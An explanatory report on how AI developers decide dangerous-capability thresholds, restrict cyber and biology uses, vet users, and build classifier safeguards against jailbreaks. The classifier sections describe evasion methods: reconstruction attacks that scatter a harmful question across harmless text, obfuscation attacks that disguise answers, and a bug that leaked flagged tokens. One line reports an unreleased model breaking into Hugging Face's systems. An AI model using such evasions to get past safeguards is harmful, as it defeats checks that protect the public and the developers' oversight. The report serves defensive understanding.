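Restricting a model that has probably not crossed a threshold makes sense if the developer wants to rule the danger out, which requires much stronger evidence than concluding that the danger is unlikely.

Anthropic first applied this reasoning to a release with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7 was far enough below the weapons threshold to need only the baseline protections. Opus 4 did clearly better on some of the tests, and some outside red teamers said it was qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic assessed at about the same time, improved less and did not come close to the threshold. For Opus 4, Anthropic could not rule out the need for ASL-3 protections, but it could rule out the need for the next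 standard up, ASL-4. It released Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections while it was still determining whether the model required them.

Anthropic had found that it takes longer to determine whether a model has crossed a threshold as the model gets closer to it. Waiting for proof before adding safeguards would have meant either delaying the release or letting people use the model without them in the meantime.

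OpenAI made a similar decision two months later with ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI treated the system as High capability in biology and chemistry and turned on the matching safeguards, even though it did not have definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

Let p be the chance that the model has the dangerous capability, L the expected harm that the safeguards would avert if it does, and C the cost of the safeguards, including the legitimate work they block. The safeguards avert p × L of harm on average, so they are worth applying when p × L is greater than C, which means when p is greater than C/L. With invented values of 1 for C and 50 for L, the developer should apply them whenever p is above 2%.

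If the chance is 10%, the model probably lacks the capability, so a developer can truthfully report that it has not crossed the threshold. But the safeguards would still avert harm worth 5 on average, at a cost of 1.

A reassuring test often changes nothing, probably because it doesn't lower the estimated risk enough. Using the same numbers as before, suppose a model with the capability would fail the test 20% of the time, perhaps because the testers did not know how to get the best out of it, while a model without it would fail 90% of the time. A failed test then lowers the chance that the model has the capability from 10% to about 2.4%. That is still above the 2% threshold, so the safeguards stay.

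Nobody knows L or C precisely, and the cut-off depends heavily on both. If attackers could get around the safeguards half the time, L would fall to 25 and the cut-off would rise to 4%. If L were 5,000, the cut-off would be 0.02%, and probably no test could justify removing the safeguards. Developers therefore have to take the cost seriously, or the rule would justify restricting almost anything. Anthropic greatly reduced Fable 5's biology blocks two months after release, which suggests that it had initially accepted a higher cost than necessary.

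The precautionary rule also leaves the developer free to decide when to use it. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, another LessWrong post, argues that thresholds like CB-2 are biased towards "not crossed". One missing ability is enough to show that a model hasn't crossed the threshold, but showing that it has requires evidence about the whole process of making a weapon, which would be unethical to test from start to finish. The post proposes adding warning levels below the threshold, based on measurements such as how quickly teams finish a task with the model or how much they have to correct it. The developer would decide in advance how large a change triggers more protection.

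Anthropic already collects numbers that a rule could use, such as graders' estimates of how long the teams' work would have taken without the model. A rule tied to the increase in those estimates between Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 would have made a voluntary restriction mandatory. But the estimates cover only a few reports, and a developer that committed to them might add or remove safeguards because the graders had changed their minds.

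### Cybersecurity

In cybersecurity, a developer can often test the dangerous ability itself, because a program can check whether an attack works. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that helped develop several of Anthropic's virology tests, argues in *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* that biological capability is harder to observe and measure.

Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 with its safeguards off. In one test, the model started from known crashes in Firefox 147 and had to write an exploit, a working attack that uses a flaw. It succeeded in 245 of 250 trials, compared with 221 for Mythos 5 and 131 for Opus 5. The test left out the browser's sandbox, which isolates web content from the rest of the computer, and other defences, so the 98% success rate does not show how often the model could break into a normal copy of Firefox.

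On ExploitBench, which uses 41 flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, Mythos 5.1 produced full exploits in 222 of 410 runs. In half of the runs, the test software prompted the model to continue if it stopped early. This raised the average number of steps completed towards full control only from 11.8 to 12.6 out of 16.

The model had less success when it also had to find the flaw. In an internal test on open-source software, it received about 830 starting points and no hints about where the flaws were. It took control of the program on 17 targets, compared with 13 for Mythos 5 and 4 for Opus 5. It found at least a crash in nearly 79% of trials, about the same as the two older models, so the improvement was in turning flaws into attacks.

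Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has no threshold for cyberattacks, so these results could not trigger any action under it. Anthropic still blocked exploit work on Fable 5.1 and planned to allow it for vetted users of Mythos 5.1. When it released Opus 5.5, Anthropic reported that the model did at least as well as Mythos 5.1 on all of these cyber tests, but saw no sign that it could develop "novel offensive capabilities". Even when a program grades the tests, someone has to decide how well a high score on known flaws predicts performance on new ones.

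OpenAI has a formal threshold to apply. In OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, the company said it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, which was then unreleased. It based this conclusion on expert opinion and a few days of internal tests. By the time it released Astra on 3 September, it had decided that the model had reached the threshold.

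OpenAI says it gave Astra this rating because, with the right tools and access, the model can find previously unreported flaws and devise its own attacks on a wide range of well-defended targets without human direction at every stage. The expert-led attacks on a hardened browser and operating system came close to demonstrating this ability directly. No biology test in Anthropic's assessment comes as close to what CB-2 describes.

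Benchmark scores would have been weaker grounds for a threshold decision. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench but 42.4% on ExploitGym, a larger test of turning known flaws into attacks. ExploitBench can't measure any improvement beyond Astra's perfect score, and the ExploitGym score doesn't show whether Astra has crossed a threshold. Comparing scores across companies is also risky. Anthropic warns that its ExploitBench results may not be comparable with others, because it ran the test with safeguards off and used the same standard tools for every model.

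OpenAI's Critical threshold also applies during development, so the rating affected more than the public release. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) lists stricter isolation, monitoring of the model's use of tools, and encryption of checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Android Central reports that, at release, ordinary users could get help with defensive work such as reviewing code for security flaws, but OpenAI blocked exploit creation.

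Ordinary users of Astra and Fable 5.1 therefore faced similar limits, even though only OpenAI had a cyber threshold in its main framework. The formal rating made more difference inside OpenAI, where it required safeguards before anyone outside the company could use the model.

### Developers judging their own models

In all of these cases, the company that wanted to release the model also decided whether it was dangerous. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agrees that the model probably has not crossed CB-2, but objects to how Anthropic reached that conclusion. The red teaming may have involved fewer than ten experts, and Anthropic disclosed no independent assessment of the biological risk, although it had given outside organisations access to a version of the model for other risks, such as automated AI research.

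In the biology tests, SecureBio and other outside organisations helped create the virology tasks, Dyno graded the RNA designs, and independent experts scored the tabletop exercise. Anthropic also says that outside evaluators contribute to its risk decisions in general. This outside involvement makes it harder to dismiss the individual results as self-serving. But Anthropic chose which tests to run and how much each one counted, and because no formula turned the scores into a decision, those choices largely determined the outcome.

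The critique suggests giving an outside assessor all the unpublished evidence and the chance to ask follow-up questions. This seems practical, since SecureBio has already described such an arrangement for one of Anthropic's periodic risk reports. But it would take time, and the critique predicts that developers will have less time before each release as models improve faster. It recommends new automated tests so that decisions depend less on slow expert panels. Its authors were not aware of any such test that Anthropic had introduced for CB-2 since 28 May.

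## Deciding which uses to block, and for whom

Once a threshold decision establishes that a model needs safeguards, the developer must still choose which requests to block, and for whom. After tests showed that Mythos 5.1 could turn known flaws into working exploits, Anthropic had to decide whether to block only exploit development or also the earlier search for flaws, and whether a bank's security team should face the same limits as an anonymous customer.

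Test results influence which uses a developer blocks. By the time Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it had found that models of this class could write exploits and carry out several other stages of a cyberattack, such as scouting a network and moving between machines. It therefore designed its cyber blocks to cover offensive work in general. Anthropic had to judge separately how much defensive work to give up, because test results could not determine that.

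### Four categories of cybersecurity work

Later that summer, Anthropic published the list that it wanted Fable 5's classifiers to follow. It has four categories.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware; sabotaging a water supply; hiding an attack from antivirus software | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits; authorised break-in tests; security tests of payment systems | Block until Anthropic can limit access to trusted people |
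| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly reachable systems; finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Fixing known flaws; analysing logs; taking malware apart to see how it works | Allow, apart from mistakes |

Anthropic prohibits a use when it offers attackers far more than it offers defenders. Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay, is an easy case. Hiding from antivirus software is a harder one, because defenders also do it regularly, for instance to test whether a company would notice an intruder. Anthropic prohibits it anyway, because it is common in real attacks and can do a lot of harm.

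Two tasks that involve the same malware (malicious software) can fall at opposite ends of the list. Taking it apart to understand it is benign, but debugging it is prohibited because that makes it a more effective weapon.

The text of a request in the high-risk category doesn't show whether the work is legitimate. In a penetration test, for example, a company pays specialists to break into its own systems, and they take much the same steps as criminals would. Legitimacy depends on who they are and whether the owner agreed, and a classifier that reads only the text can't check either. Anthropic therefore blocked the whole category on Fable 5 as a stopgap until it could vet users.

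Anthropic also considers what other models can do when it rates the risk of searching for software flaws. It treats finding a flaw as low-risk if other widely available models could find it too. An attacker blocked by Fable could use one of those models, so the block would mainly hurt people trying to fix the flaw. Finding a flaw that those models would miss is high-risk because it would give attackers a new capability.

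This baseline moves as competing models improve, unlike the fixed baselines OpenAI and Anthropic use for biological weapons. A search that is high-risk today could become low-risk when a competitor releases a better model, even if Fable stays the same. A moving baseline is easier to defend in cybersecurity than in biology, because developers can often patch a flaw soon after someone reports it.

The rule is hard to apply, though, because a classifier has to act before anyone knows which flaw the model will find, let alone whether another model could have found it. Anthropic needs to base the decision on something visible in the request.

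### Source code and compiled programs

One visible feature is whether a program is in source code, the text that programmers write, or compiled into a binary, the version that a computer runs. Software companies often give their customers only the binary. With Fable 5.1, in September, Anthropic allowed users to search for vulnerabilities but kept sending requests for exploit writing, penetration tests and searches of compiled programs to its weaker Opus models.

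The case for letting models search for software flaws is that defenders gain more than attackers when someone finds and responsibly reports one. Anthropic notes that the security community and the US government have long taken this view. But attackers sometimes build exploits from public reports or patches, so Anthropic blocks its models from turning a flaw into an exploit. Defenders can often repair a flaw without the working exploit that an attacker would need to use it.

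Anthropic's announcement does not explain the exception for compiled programs, but both of its tests support it. People who have the source code often maintain it, so they can fix what they find. Someone with only the compiled version usually can't, and may be studying another company's product. Compiled code is also harder to search, so probably fewer rival models can do it well.

The distinction is rough. Attackers can also read open-source code, and a hospital checking a device it has bought may have only the compiled program. But a classifier can detect whether code is source or compiled, and it can't detect the user's intentions.

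### The safety margin

Even with a clear list, classifiers make mistakes. If Anthropic set the boundary exactly where high-risk work begins, some dangerous requests would look slightly safer than they are and get through. It therefore sets a stricter boundary, so that only requests that look very clearly safe pass. The safety margin consists of the requests this blocks that would otherwise be permitted.

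Suppose a classifier gives every request a danger score and blocks those above a cut-off, and that users send 100 dangerous requests and 10,000 safe ones. A high cut-off blocks 90 of the dangerous requests and 100 safe ones. A lower cut-off blocks 98 dangerous requests and 1,500 safe ones. Stopping eight more dangerous requests therefore means blocking 1,400 more safe ones, or 175 for each. That is a bad trade if the eight requests are about scanning a public website, but possibly a good one if any of them could lead to an attack on a power grid.

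Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for its previous models, so it blocked a large fraction of low-risk work on Fable 5 even though it did not find that work very concerning.

### Why Fable 5 launched with almost no biology

In biology, Anthropic blocked a much wider range of uses. It had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. With Fable 5, it was no longer sure this was enough, because it worried about well-resourced attackers and its models had become better at practical scientific work. For example, Mythos 5 had beaten specialised protein software on the gene-therapy virus test, and the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

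Anthropic responded by sending most biology and chemistry requests to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. It did the same with requests that seemed to be part of distillation, in which someone collects a model's answers to train a competing model. Anthropic reasoned that a model trained this way could reach the public without safeguards, though blocking distillation also protects its business.

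The cyber list mostly sorts requests by what the user is trying to do. Sorting by purpose is harder in biology, because legitimate and harmful projects can share many of the same steps. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of live vaccines, which scientists make by growing the pathogen the vaccine protects against. The blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom that makes blood pressure drop sharply. Because of this overlap, a trained attacker can present a weapons project as ordinary research.

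Anthropic did not yet have a classifier that could make these distinctions reliably. It could release Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked, or hold the whole model back for an estimated weeks or months, by its own reckoning. It chose the early release, and Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative". The narrower biology classifier arrived 59 days after the launch, so people who didn't need the model for biology might otherwise have waited about two months for it.

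The pharmaphorum article *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports a quick backlash from AI researchers when they learned that questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity would go to an older model. Biologists had particular reason to be annoyed. Anthropic's launch announcement said its protein designers had used Mythos 5 to speed up parts of drug design about tenfold, but a drug researcher who tried the same work on Fable 5 would mostly have got answers from Opus 4.8.

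Anthropic reported at launch that its safeguards intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions. That average includes everyone who used Fable to write software or summarise documents, so it is a poor guide to the rate for a virologist, who might have triggered the safeguards in nearly every session. Anthropic acknowledged that even after the August update, Fable 5 was not usable for professional biology research or drug development, because dual-use requests still went to an Opus model.

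Security workers had a different complaint, that they couldn't adjust the safeguards to suit their work. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* describes the safeguards as a control that customers depend on but don't operate. A security team can see that Fable handed over a request, but it can't change which requests Fable hands over. Forrester also argues that the release widened the gap between organisations that can get and afford Mythos and those that can't.

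Most other users seem to lose much less. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding by AI agents, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% with its safeguards on, while Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. On a scientific research benchmark in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the two current models differ by less than one percentage point.

Anthropic's reply that the alternative was delay is strong, but it doesn't fully answer the biologists. Biologists kept the Opus models they already had, and everyone else got a better model about two months earlier. But on launch day, Anthropic had a way for selected cyber defenders to use Mythos 5 and only a plan for biologists. It had enrolled the first participants in a biology programme by the start of September. Having that programme ready in June would have helped professional researchers without making Fable less restrictive.

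### One model with two levels of access

Because Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, Anthropic can unblock a use for one group without training another model. But anyone who bypasses Fable's safeguards gets the same capabilities as a Mythos user.

Mythos users approved for cybersecurity still face the biology safeguards, and vice versa. This makes sense because a certificate in penetration testing is irrelevant to whether someone should get help with virology.

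Outside organisations first used Mythos through Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026. *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access* (Nolan, 2026) reported that members would use the unreleased Claude Mythos Preview to prepare their defences. The first members, about 50 organisations, worked on some of the world's most important software. By June they had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

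Anthropic then invited about 150 more organisations, each of which had to meet its security requirements. They included companies in power, water, healthcare and communications, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). The article also cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency had received access. A week later, Project Glasswing members could upgrade to Mythos 5 with its cyber safeguards lifted.

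Anthropic also shares some of the model's benefits without giving people direct use of it. In August, it added Mythos 5 to Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws and suggests patches for a person to review (Anthropic, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). This lets customers fix their software without being able to ask Mythos for an exploit.

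### The Cyber Verification Program

Glasswing was too small to serve most security teams. Anthropic also had a Cyber Verification Program, but it had only one access tier and covered only Opus and Sonnet models. On 6 October, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced three tiers, all of which include Mythos. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the current terms.

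| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations that do security work | Penetration-testing firms and in-house teams | Teams authorised to attack-test critical systems |
| What it unlocks | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported flaws | Penetration tests, attack tools, exploits | Tests of systems such as power grids and bank transfers; research on the most severe techniques |
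| Main checks | Identity or business registration, login security | Also proof of professional testing and background checks | In-depth review with the US government |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

An organisation that wants the model to write exploits needs Red Team Access. An in-house team must provide evidence of its company's security programme, such as a recognised certificate or a paid bug bounty that has run for at least a year. It must also name the team's leader, confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and show professional qualifications, published work or a redacted test report.

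A testing firm can qualify with an industry accreditation or recent public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without either needs a business registration at least one year old, public information about its services, two certified testers, and a recent client reference or similar document.

The tiers don't match the four categories exactly. Anthropic lists incident response and taking malware apart as benign on Fable 5, but also as reasons to apply for Defense Access. Because of the safety margin, some defenders may therefore need approval to do benign work reliably, though Anthropic says everyday secure coding doesn't require it.

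The prohibited category seems to be less absolute than its name suggests, because a vetted team can probably do some of the work that Anthropic prohibits on Fable. Every tier bans mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which overload a system to make it unavailable), physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request with a stated malicious purpose. Anthropic doesn't include hiding from antivirus software among these examples, and Red Team Access covers imitating real attackers, which often involves such hiding.

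Approval normally covers only an organisation's own systems. A company that wants to serve clients needs separate permission for each service or product. Anthropic accepts services in which the company's staff operate the model and review everything before the client sees it. It also accepts defensive products whose users can't direct the model or see its raw output. Products that let customers prompt the model are not yet eligible, because they would give access to people who haven't been vetted.

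### Access for biologists

The Life Sciences Verification Program serves the same purpose for biology. Anthropic developed it with the US government and vets the organisations that take part. The program gives life science professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that permit more research and development. In June, Anthropic planned to start with a small number of researchers from organisations that do basic research or turn it into treatments. When it released Mythos 5.2 in November, it invited organisations in biomedical research to apply.

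OpenAI's equivalent puts much of the responsibility on the research institution. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires an applicant to have a verifiable identity, a connection to the institution and the authority to apply on its behalf. The proposed research must also fit the institution's mission. A participant can use OpenAI's main models only for the activities in its approved application, such as vaccine development, diagnostics or supervised teaching.

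The institution also confirms that it has a channel for reporting misconduct, reviews who has access, and has named someone to watch for insider threats. If it suspects misuse or unauthorised access, it must tell OpenAI within 24 hours. Organisations that want OpenAI's most capable biology models, sold as GPT-Rosalind, have to apply separately.

OpenAI also describes a special access programme for selected institutions that already have service agreements with it. It acknowledges that its standard safeguards create "high friction" for some legitimate researchers. It considers each institution's biosafety and security controls and intended use. Approved institutions get more detailed answers on dual-use subjects, but OpenAI still blocks help with weaponisation and monitors their use.

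Axios reported in June that OpenAI gave unrestricted access to its cyber-capable models only to vetted security researchers and to government and corporate partners. In *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*, Liu describes applying to Anthropic's cyber programme after joining OpenAI's, Trusted Access for Cyber, and considers the two similar.

### What verification can establish

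Verification can show that an applicant exists and has a plausible reason to do sensitive work. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check at the source, such as a public registry, and says a screenshot or LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. A long public record of finding flaws is hard to fake quickly.

But verification can't show what an approved user will do next month, or whether someone will steal that user's account. Some conditions also rely on the applicant's word. Organisations attest that they have the required login and device security, and in-house teams confirm that they get permission for their tests. Anthropic can withdraw access if it discovers that an applicant misled it, but by then the applicant may have obtained what they wanted.

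An imperfect check on applicants can still be useful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one applicant in 1,000 is malicious, and that the check approves 10% of malicious applicants and 80% of honest ones. About one in 8,000 approved users would then be malicious. A programme with 8,000 users would still include about one attacker, but it would be much safer than giving everyone access to the same abilities.

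An attacker who gets past these checks is likely to be one of the more capable ones. An amateur criminal would struggle to produce a year-old company, two certified testers and a client reference, but an intelligence service could do it with some planning. Paperwork therefore works least well against the well-resourced attackers that Anthropic cites as a reason for its wide biology blocks. US intelligence agencies believe that several states probably have active biological or chemical weapons programmes.

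The other conditions limit the damage from a bad approval. Seat limits reduce the number of people who could misuse access or lose control of an account. Anthropic requires customers to replace Defense Access keys (the codes that let software connect to a model) at least every seven days until 15 December 2026, when it will stop accepting keys for that tier. It also keeps records of participants' use by default to check for misuse. OpenAI's insider-threat rules address the risk of a dishonest employee at an otherwise honest institution.

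### Who is left out

The strictest checks favour people who work for established organisations. An independent researcher can get Defense Access with a government photo ID, and possibly a live selfie, but can't apply for the higher tiers. This affects bug bounty hunters, who earn money by finding flaws in companies' products. Defense Access lets them check whether a flaw is real but not develop an exploit, which requires the Red Team tier. Some companies may want to see a working exploit before they pay.

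New firms may have to wait until their registration is a year old. People on Claude's free plan can't apply to the cyber programme. A skilled amateur without an institution would have trouble meeting OpenAI's terms for biology, even if the project were harmless.

Access has also depended on nationality. Glasswing's June expansion covered more than 15 countries, but in September Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to certain US organisations while it worked with the US government to extend access abroad. European and American hospitals can face the same attackers, so a delay like this weakens security outside the United States. The government's involvement may help identify foreign front companies, but it also gives the United States influence over who can use the best defensive tools.

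Some of these exclusions are easier to justify than others. Few people need to attack-test a power grid, and those who do can usually prove that they have permission. Excluding individuals from ordinary exploit work is harder to justify, because many good security researchers work alone. One middle option would let individuals develop exploits only against software whose owner has registered with Anthropic. This would help some of these researchers, but Anthropic would have to check the target of each request, which is harder than checking a person once.

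### Keeping a model back

A developer can also decide that no list or application form is good enough yet. Anthropic reached that conclusion about general access to Mythos Preview in April and said that wider release would depend on stronger safeguards. Its concern was that attackers could use the model to exploit known flaws before many organisations had installed the patches. Axios reports that in one test Mythos needed only 31 minutes to write an exploit for a Windows flaw that was already public.

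Blocking a whole subject, as Anthropic did with biology on Fable 5, works best when most customers don't need that subject. It works less well when the dangerous ability is close to what people mainly use the model for. Writing an exploit takes many of the same skills as fixing ordinary software, so blocking anything that resembles an exploit would interrupt a lot of normal programming. Until a classifier can separate the two well enough, withholding the model may be the only safe choice.

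Giving a model to a few defenders first also lets them fix flaws before attackers have similar tools, as Glasswing's members did. That head start lasts only until another developer releases a comparable model. In the meantime, nobody outside the group can use the model, even for harmless work.

Withholding a model from all customers prevents them from misusing it, but the developer's own staff still run it. OpenAI had not released the model that broke into Hugging Face's systems, so no restriction on customer access would have prevented the break-in.

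## Classifiers that block or reroute requests during use

Developers can enforce a list of blocked uses only if software can recognise those uses in live traffic. They train the model to refuse such requests, but jailbreaks can get past this training, so they also run classifiers alongside the model. A useful classifier has to catch disguised requests, allow ordinary ones, and be fast and cheap enough to run on every conversation.

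Anthropic has published detailed accounts of how it builds its Constitutional Classifiers. It designed them to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and later adapted the approach to cybersecurity.

### Building a classifier

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the original method, which uses models trained specifically to judge every exchange. Giving a general-purpose language model instructions to do this would have been simpler, but the specialised models cost less to run, and developers can correct them with more training when someone finds a weakness.

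Building the classifier starts with a constitution, a written list of what it should block and allow. (Anthropic uses the same word for a separate document about Claude's values.) For chemical weapons, the blocked categories include acquiring, purifying and mass-producing restricted chemicals, while the allowed categories include high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals. Without the allowed categories, the classifier would be more likely to treat all chemistry as dangerous.

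A helpful-only model then writes requests in each category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Another language model removes any refusals. Because the examples are synthetic, Anthropic can cover a new threat by changing the rules and generating more data, without waiting for real attacks.

To prepare the classifier for people who disguise their requests, the researchers translated and paraphrased the examples and wrapped them in known jailbreaks. They also had a helpful-only model invent new attacks, including some that unfold over several messages. They added harmless requests to reduce false positives.

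They fine-tuned two language models on this data. The input classifier reads the user's request. The output classifier reads the answer as the main model writes it and, after each token, estimates the chance that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes the trigger level, the system stops the answer.

The researchers tried many combinations of trigger levels for the two classifiers and chose the one that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false positives. One limit was that the classifiers could add no more than half a percentage point to the false-positive rate on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. In effect, the developer decides how many harmless requests it is willing to block, then accepts whatever share of jailbreaks the classifiers can catch within that limit.

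Even when a classifier works, a bug in the software around it can let flagged text reach the user. During testing, one report seemed to show a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a software error that let through up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged the answer.

### What the first version achieved

The published results come from several versions of the classifiers. Anthropic ran the main test with human attackers on a prototype that refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, its chatbot. The prototype withstood more than 3,000 hours of attempts to find a universal jailbreak, but it refused far too often to be usable.

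Anthropic then built a more practical version for chemical weapons and tested it with automated attacks on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The classifiers reduced the share of jailbreak attempts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 additional refusals. They also increased the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7%.

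The 86% is higher than it would be for a random set of attacks, because the researchers had removed prompts that failed even on a helpful-only model. The small increase in refusals depends on the classifier covering only chemical weapons. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the prototype's broader rules, which covered all four kinds of weapon, the false-positive rate was about 1.74%. Even the chemical version caused noticeably more false positives on chemistry questions than on general traffic.

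The best evidence that the classifiers could resist human attackers came from the prototype. The low refusal rate was measured on a different system, which those attackers had not tried to break.

### Constitutional Classifiers++

Further testing revealed two ways around the original design. In a reconstruction attack, someone scatters a harmful question across harmless text, such as the functions of a computer program, and asks the model to put it back together, so the input classifier receives only harmless fragments. In an obfuscation attack, the model disguises its answer, for example by calling chemical reagents "food flavorings", so the output classifier receives what looks like a recipe.

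These disguises also make the model less capable. On a difficult science test, Claude Opus 4 normally got 74.2% of the questions right, but it got only 32.3% right under one such attack and 49% under another. The gap between those two scores suggests that a cleverer disguise could preserve more of the model's ability.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (January 2026), Cunningham, Wei and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. This caught more attacks but needed about 50% more computing. To reduce the computing needed, they added a smaller language model that checked all traffic first and passed about 10% of it to the exchange classifier. Many false alarms were acceptable at this first stage because a flag led only to another check.

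The final version replaces the smaller model with a probe. The probe computes a score from the internal activations Claude already produces as it writes an answer, multiplying them by learned weights and adding up the results. The researchers estimate that a probe for a medium-sized open model needs about 377,000 operations per token. Even a small separate classifier would need about 8 billion, more than 20,000 times as many.

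The probe was harder to train than to run because each training example has one label for the whole exchange, but the probe has to produce a score at every token. Suppose two conversations start with the same harmless paragraph and only one of them turns into instructions for a weapon. Ordinary training would push the probe towards predicting a 50% chance of harm throughout the shared paragraph.

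Cunningham and colleagues made two changes to deal with this. They averaged the scores over 16 tokens, so that a single odd word would not trigger the system. They also gave some positions in the conversation more influence on training than others. If z_t is the averaged score at position t, that position gets a weight of

w_t = exp(z_t) / Σ exp(z_s),

where the sum covers every position s in the exchange. If three positions score −4, −4 and 3, the last one gets more than 99% of the weight. In a harmful exchange, training therefore concentrates on the part that already looks harmful and mostly ignores the innocent opening. In a harmless exchange, it concentrates on the probe's worst false alarm. The probe resisted jailbreaks best when the researchers used both changes.

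When the probe's score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model. The system then calculates

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

Combining the scores helps because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. On jailbreak attempts, their scores were less correlated than those of two language-model classifiers.

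| Design | Computing cost, relative to the original design | Serious jailbreaks per 1,000 attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Small language model, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a combined score | 3.5% | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The clearest improvement is in how much compute the classifiers use. Anthropic estimates that the final design adds roughly 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4. The percentage would be higher for a model that uses less compute, because the classifier would still use about the same amount.

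The improvement in robustness is less certain. The rates in the table come from 13, 2, 5 and 1 serious jailbreaks, so finding one more could have changed the order of the last three designs. The original design still looks clearly worse than the others.

Refusals fell by less than the 87% Anthropic reports. That figure compares the final system's rate of 0.05% with the 0.38 points measured for the original system in the earlier study. When Cunningham and colleagues ran their own implementation of the original design, it refused only 0.073% of traffic, and the final rate is about a third lower than that. The two intermediate designs refused even less than the final one.

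The 0.05% figure comes from a month-long shadow deployment that began on 1 December 2025, in which the system ran on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic without affecting the answers. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and more than 99% of that passed the second check. Some of the flagged requests may have been harmful, so the 0.05% is not strictly a false-positive rate.

### The same design in cybersecurity

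Anthropic's cyber safeguards for Fable 5 use the same two stages, a probe on all traffic and then a trained language-model classifier. The safeguards combine the results of both. Anthropic described the same arrangement for Fable 5.1 in September.

To train the system, Anthropic collected examples of prohibited cyber exchanges and altered them to resemble the jailbreaks that worried it most. It then repeatedly added attacks from automated attackers. It gave more weight to long tasks in which the model works as an agent, because these make widespread abuse possible.

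OpenAI's published design for biology also has two stages. According to Cunningham and colleagues, a fast classifier checks only whether the content is about biology, and a second classifier that uses more compute examines the exchanges that are. Anthropic's researchers instead trained their probe to look for jailbreak attempts from the start.

Recognising a subject is easier than recognising harm, so a topic filter should rarely miss a dangerous request that is openly about biology. But it sends biology homework to the more compute-intensive classifier too, and it could miss a weapons question disguised as a cooking question. A probe that detects harm can escalate fewer requests, but it has to do this harder task with very little computing.

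Anthropic may have moved closer to OpenAI's approach for cybersecurity. In June it wrote that the probe escalated "suspicious" traffic, and in September that the probe escalated traffic flagged as "cyber related". This could be only a change of wording, but a broad filter would make sense for Fable because many of the blocked uses are ordinary professional work and don't involve a jailbreak.

OpenAI also uses probes on GPT-6 Astra, while Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* leaves the design of such safeguards open.

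### How the two stages work together

Harmful requests are rare, so most of the requests a two-stage system blocks are harmless, even if the system is accurate. The following example uses invented numbers for a probe and a classifier.

| | Harmless exchanges | Harmful exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 10,000,000 | 10 |
| Escalated by the probe | 400,000 (4%) | 9.8 (98%) |
| Then flagged by the classifier | 10,000 (2.5% of those escalated) | 9.5 (97% of those escalated) |
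| Overall rate | 0.1% | About 95% |

The system catches nine or ten of the ten harmful exchanges and blocks 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one in 1,000 blocked exchanges is harmful. Catching all ten would barely change that proportion. Reducing the false-positive rate from 0.1% to 0.01% would cut the number of harmless exchanges blocked to 1,000.

Blocking 1,000 harmless questions to stop one serious step towards a biological weapon could easily be worthwhile, but it would be much harder to defend banning 1,000 people on the same evidence, because a single flag reveals so little about the user.

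The system would require little extra computing. If the classifier uses a quarter as much computing as the main model, running it on 4% of traffic would add about 1% to the total, compared with 25% for running it on all traffic.

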